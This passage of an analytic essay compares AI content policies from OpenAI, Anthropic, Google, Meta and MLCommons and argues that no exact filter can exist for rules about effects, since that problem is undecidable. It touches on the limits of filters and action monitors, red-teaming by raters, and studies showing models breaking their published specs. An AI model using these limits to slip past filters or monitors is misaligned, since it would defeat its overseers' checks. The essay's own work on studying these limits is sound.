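An algorithm can always check whether an output breaks a rule against listed phrases, but not whether it breaks a rule against computer programs that would ever do something harmful. Suppose a program P does nothing harmful, and a new program runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless.

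Amer and colleagues extend this reasoning to harm that happens through a recipient. They call a recipient instructable if there is a mechanical way to turn any program into a message that makes the recipient carry out the program exactly. The message "run P, and if it finishes, delete the files" leads such a recipient to do harm exactly when P finishes. So no exact guard can exist for a policy that forbids all and only the messages that lead the recipient to a harmful action.

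The corollary concerns instructable recipients, which follow every instruction perfectly and have unlimited time and memory, so it does not prove that no filter can fully protect human readers. A computer that runs the model's code comes close to being such a recipient, but a person reading a diet plan does not. Amer and colleagues write that the corollary "is not a theorem about persuasion". People's reactions may be impossible to predict perfectly, but showing this would require a different argument.

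The main theorem has limits too. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of verdicts would in principle be an exact guard, though nobody could compile it in practice. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum for how often a filter errs in use, since infinitely many mistakes can all fall on strings that hardly ever occur. For example, a guard could pass only the permitted strings in a large finite collection. It would never pass a forbidden string, and if the collection covered nearly all of what the model writes, it would rarely block a permitted one.

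It is sometimes easier to be exact about actions than about text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it sees every action and can stop it. With such a monitor, a developer could guarantee that an agent never emails the verse in case 5 to an address outside the user's contacts, but not how the recipients would feel about the verse.

### A vague standard, unknown facts or no algorithm

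People who doubt that a policy can cover audience-dependent harm may have any of three failures in mind, and the remedies differ.

The standard may be vague. "Do not write anything harmful to vulnerable people" leaves open who is vulnerable, and how severe and how likely the harm must be. Two raters who knew everything about the reader in case 4 could still disagree about whether the plan breaks this rule. More data would not settle their disagreement, because the developer has not decided what to forbid.

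Sometimes a rule is clear but the facts needed to apply it are unknown. Under the rule "Do not give diet advice with more than a 1% chance of causing a relapse", a given answer either complies or doesn't, but the developer may not know whether the chance is 0.5% or 3%. Research on actual readers or a well-chosen question to the user would help.

Finally, there may be no algorithm that can always decide whether an output breaks a rule. "Do not write a program that will ever delete the user's files" is a clear rule, and the program's text may contain everything that determines whether it complies, yet no filter can classify every program correctly. The developer has to limit what the programs can do, for instance by setting a maximum running time, or watch them while they run.

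The sceptical argument is about unknown facts, so the decidability result does not support it. If someone made a table of the thousand readers in case 4 and marked whether the plan would harm each one, a program could look up any reader, because the table is finite. But nobody can fill in the table, because nobody knows which readers the plan would harm.

Even so, Amer and colleagues make a practical recommendation that suits case 4. They suggest that a rule about meaning or effect should state the error rate it tolerates, the pattern of use it assumes and the kind of adversary it has to withstand. A developer might promise, for instance, that in ordinary use no more than one in a thousand people who receive diet advice will suffer serious harm from it. Researchers could test that promise by following a sample of users and comparing them with similar people who received different advice.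 But the promise would not settle what the model should write to the woman who is asking for a plan now, so the policy would also need narrower rules, such as a minimum number of calories and a question to ask first.

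## What developers' current content policies say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban the use of its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". They do not define "harmful" or set a minimum number of calories, so someone has to decide whether a 1,000-calorie meal plan for an adult with no sign of illness facilitates disordered eating. The policies are rules for customers, while OpenAI covers what the model itself should write in a separate document, the Model Spec. Anthropic does so in a constitution for its model, Claude.

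### From raters' judgement to written principles

In 2022 Anthropic left the meaning of "harmful" mostly to raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked raters to provoke a model into bad behaviour and to pick the more harmful of two replies. The researchers deliberately did not define "helpful" or "harmless", and the raters' preferences matched their own only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A second model learned to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions guided the training, so the trained model learned one group's unwritten sense of harm.

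Later that year Anthropic had a model, instead of raters, compare replies for harmfulness using a short list of principles. *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles* (Çıtak, 2026) quotes the co-founder Jared Kaplan describing a system that "supervises itself". Many of the principles still used "harmful" without defining it, so its meaning depended on the supervising model, as it had on the raters. But some principles in the list that Anthropic published in 2023 named a reference audience. One favoured the reply least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience.

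Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document that explains its reasons. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they did not cover. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the new text to generate training examples and rank replies. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude.

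OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone cannot settle what "helpful and safe" means, because people disagree about the values involved. A model also rarely has full information about a user's situation or what will happen to the text afterwards, and written rules make its replies more predictable. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them, whereas a general instruction to be safe leaves the model to set every boundary.

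The two approaches have since moved somewhat closer together. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 so that models could exercise judgement where their instructions run out. One value, harm minimization, means respecting firm boundaries and taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, care, includes following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 clauses are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though the company has reworded many passages.

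### Mostly rules about acts

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's policy forbids hateful content that targets protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes" (OpenAI, 2025). The clause doesn't specify an audience or require that the content affect one. It describes a type of act, as a policy should under Langton's and McGowan's theories.

OpenAI's policy still depends on a norm about which exclusions are unfair. In one of its examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate that rules out white people, and the model should write the advertisement without the exclusion. In another, the user wants to rule out parents, and the model should comply. Both advertisements would exclude people in nearly the same words, but OpenAI considers only the first exclusion unfair. Its list of protected groups ends with "etc.", which leaves the model to judge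 which other groups are protected.

Other organisations describe hateful output in similar terms. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains AILuminate, a benchmark for comparing models from different developers that sorts dangerous output into 12 categories. Its hate category covers replies that demean or dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race or religion. MLCommons treats two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, as contextual, because the same reply may be acceptable in one setting and hazardous in another. The self-harm category includes disordered eating, so the diet plan in case 4 could fall under specialised advice, where context matters, or self-harm, where it matters much less.

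The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans using the company's models for hate speech, harassment and "the insulting of others". Taken literally, the last phrase would cover a friendly roast. But Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Although the ban applies to a type of act, deciding whether to make an exception involves weighing consequences, much as in Feinberg's balancing test.

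OpenAI's usage policies, by contrast, forbid threats, harassment, defamation and "hate-based violence", but not offensive or hateful text in general. A user who asked for the ethnic joke in case 2 and kept it private would apparently break none of these rules, although the model should refuse to write the joke if it demeans the group. These two positions are consistent because a company can decline to express contempt itself without accusing the user of harming anyone.

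A few rules do concern effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025 that discourages language which could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A rater who sees one reply at a time would struggle to apply this rule. In the September 2025 version of its usage policy, Anthropic grouped disordered eating, bullying and humiliation under "psychologically or emotionally harmful content". The entries under that heading are mostly acts, such as promoting self-harm or shaming people, which are easier to recognise in a text than effects are.

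Anthropic's latest usage policy has also barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since 12 November 2026, as Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. The ban does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Unlike a rule against harming Claude, a norm against pointless cruelty would not require Anthropic to show that Claude has interests. The exemptions fit such a norm because they allow harsh words that have some purpose.

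### Consent, quotation and supplied text

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override a root rule, such as the one against hateful content. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a default, so an explicit request can override it. For example, if a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, the model should joke about his height and hair.

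Consent therefore matters a good deal when the insult is to oneself, as Feinberg thought it should, but a user cannot consent on behalf of a protected group. This distinction is sensible, since the other members of the group have not agreed to anything. The exception for requests protects third parties less well, because it depends on whether the user has instructed the model to be abusive. In the professor's case, the user is also the target. If he asked for a roast of a colleague, the instruction would be just as explicit, but the colleague would not have agreed to it. Other rules, including the usage policies' ban on harassment, have to cover that request.

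Anthropic similarly lets business customers adjust many of Claude's defaults, but does not let them make Claude demean users in ways the users would not want. This limit protects users, who often cannot see the business's instructions.

The Model Spec makes an exception that lets the model refer to or depict hateful content for critical or educational purposes if it provides suitable context and does not endorse the content. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that compares an ethnic group to parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The acceptable and unacceptable answers contain the same slogan, but the acceptable one labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, while the other only notes that it was common at the time.

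The exception does not include Bolinger's test of whether the speaker had a reasonable alternative. A model could print the slur in case 1 a dozen times and still satisfy OpenAI's clause, as long as it criticised the slur each time.

A further exception lets the model translate, summarise or correct restricted or sensitive material that the user supplies, such as a gory description, if it adds nothing dangerous. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a new version, and that other tools could produce one anyway. This argument assumes the counterfactual definition of harm and considers only the user, although a translation can also reach readers who could not understand the original.

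### Readers whom the model cannot see

Anthropic's most direct answer to the problem of unknown readers is a thought experiment in the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*. Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, so it should imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the tasks could do little harm.

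This is the expected-harm formula without the numbers. It turns a question about one stranger into a choice of policy. It suits case 4, where the person who asks for the diet plan is also the person it may harm. It suits case 5 less well, because Claude would have to imagine the satirical verse's possible readers as well as all the students who might request it.

OpenAI allows its model to write a persuasive political speech for the general public, but not one designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. The model does not need to know who will eventually read the speech, because the user has named the intended audience. OpenAI rules out tailored arguments even when a user describes himself and asks the model to change his mind, because otherwise anyone could evade the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Users could also make false claims to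 evade any policy that relaxed its standards for people who said they were robust or had consented, unless the developer could check.

Rules for minors make the recipient explicit. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors", so the reader's age is part of the definition of the forbidden act. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds that ChatGPT should take extra care when discussing body image and disordered eating with teenagers. If OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teenage rules, in effect making a teenager the reference reader.

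According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec also has a subsection on context, which covers how a model should use conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend. Better use of context should help with cases 4 and 5, but Guo and colleagues found that harmless memories could make models more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

### A detailed rule that the public rejected

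In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could write. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. One of its examples of acceptable output was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

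Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the examples involving children were errors and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about the document. A spokesman told Reuters that Meta had not revised other passages the reporters had raised. The following day, US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation.

The Meta standards clearly distinguished demeaning a group from dehumanising it and gave examples of each. This kind of guidance produced high agreement among the raters in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Raters who followed the Meta standards faithfully would have consistently approved the racist paragraph. OpenAI's clause prohibits content that "demeans" or "dehumanizes", so it would have excluded the paragraph.

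Publishing the rules might have exposed the problem sooner, because people outside the company would have read the examples. OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave for *Collective alignment* (2025). It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they did not. This broad agreement is reassuring about the document as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about a clause that matters mainly to a small religious minority, because only a handful of the people surveyed may belong to that minority.

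### How consistently models follow the rules

Models do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements taken from those rules. A program generated requests to test each statement, and the developers' own models judged whether the replies complied. A model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's own model is the judge, yet compliance differed between developers by up to 20 percentage points. The method can miss errors, because a model and a judge from the same company may misread a rule in the same way.

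In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the rules themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as being fair and being useful to a business, and gave them to 12 models from four companies. Their replies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often on the requests that divided the models most. Three leading models judged whether replies complied but agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same clauses differently.

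These figures do not measure how often models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests in which values conflict. But the results suggest that comparing models' responses is an easy way to find clauses that need rewriting. A developer could give several models the satirical verse and the rule on hateful content, and treat disagreement about whether the verse breaks the rule as a sign that the rule is unclear about religion.

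OpenAI has published its own tests, with a few representative scenarios for as many clauses as possible. In its account of the Model Spec, it attributes newer models' higher scores mainly to real improvement, and in small part to judging older models by rules written after their release. It also concedes that training can never cover every situation. Examples in the rules are supposed to help with the situations training misses, but Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer. Such examples give a model little help when considerations conflict.

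### The five cases under two policies

The table below applies Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, along with the protections for teenagers OpenAI added in December 2025. The verdicts are interpretations, since neither company discusses these exact cases.

| Case | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quoted slur | Permits it in a factual explanation that does not endorse it | Very probably permits it, as most people who ask want to understand the court case |
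| 2. Private ethnic joke | Forbids it if it demeans the group, even at the user's request | Leaves it to judgement: little harm is likely, but Claude may consider the joke inappropriate |
| 3. Unrequested demeaning remark | Forbids it | Rules it out, since the remark benefits nobody |
| 4. Low-calorie diet plan | Requires extra care for teenagers; less clear for an adult who shows no sign of illness | Depends on who is likely to ask; favours a safer plan with a warning |
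| 5. Satirical verse | Probably permits mockery of the figure, but not abuse of believers | Depends on the purpose, the likely readers and the value of satire |

The two documents lead to the same verdicts on the quoted slur and the demeaning remark, but OpenAI reaches them by classifying the act and Anthropic by weighing what the output would achieve.

Under OpenAI's rule, whether the joke is acceptable depends on whether it demeans the group, even if nobody else reads it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the lack of an audience matters but does not settle the case. *Claude’s new constitution* lists avoiding "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful" actions as part of being ethical, and an action can be inappropriate without harming anyone. But users can tell little from the word "inappropriate" about which jokes Claude will refuse.

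For the diet plan, Anthropic's approach is harder to apply because the model must estimate how many people with eating disorders send such requests. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are easier to apply, but only once the system has estimated the user's age. OpenAI has also moved from refusals towards what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. Under either policy, a good answer would most likely be a less severe plan with some advice about warning signs.

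Whether the verse is acceptable depends on a distinction between insulting a religious figure and insulting the people who revere him. OpenAI's clause protects people from hatred because of their religion, and satire of the figure does not necessarily demean them. Many believers will reject that distinction, and neither document specifies which country's readers should decide. Anthropic's 2023 list came closer to specifying this. Its principle about non-Western audiences would probably have counted against the verse if the second country was outside the West, but it would not have protected believers in a Western country.
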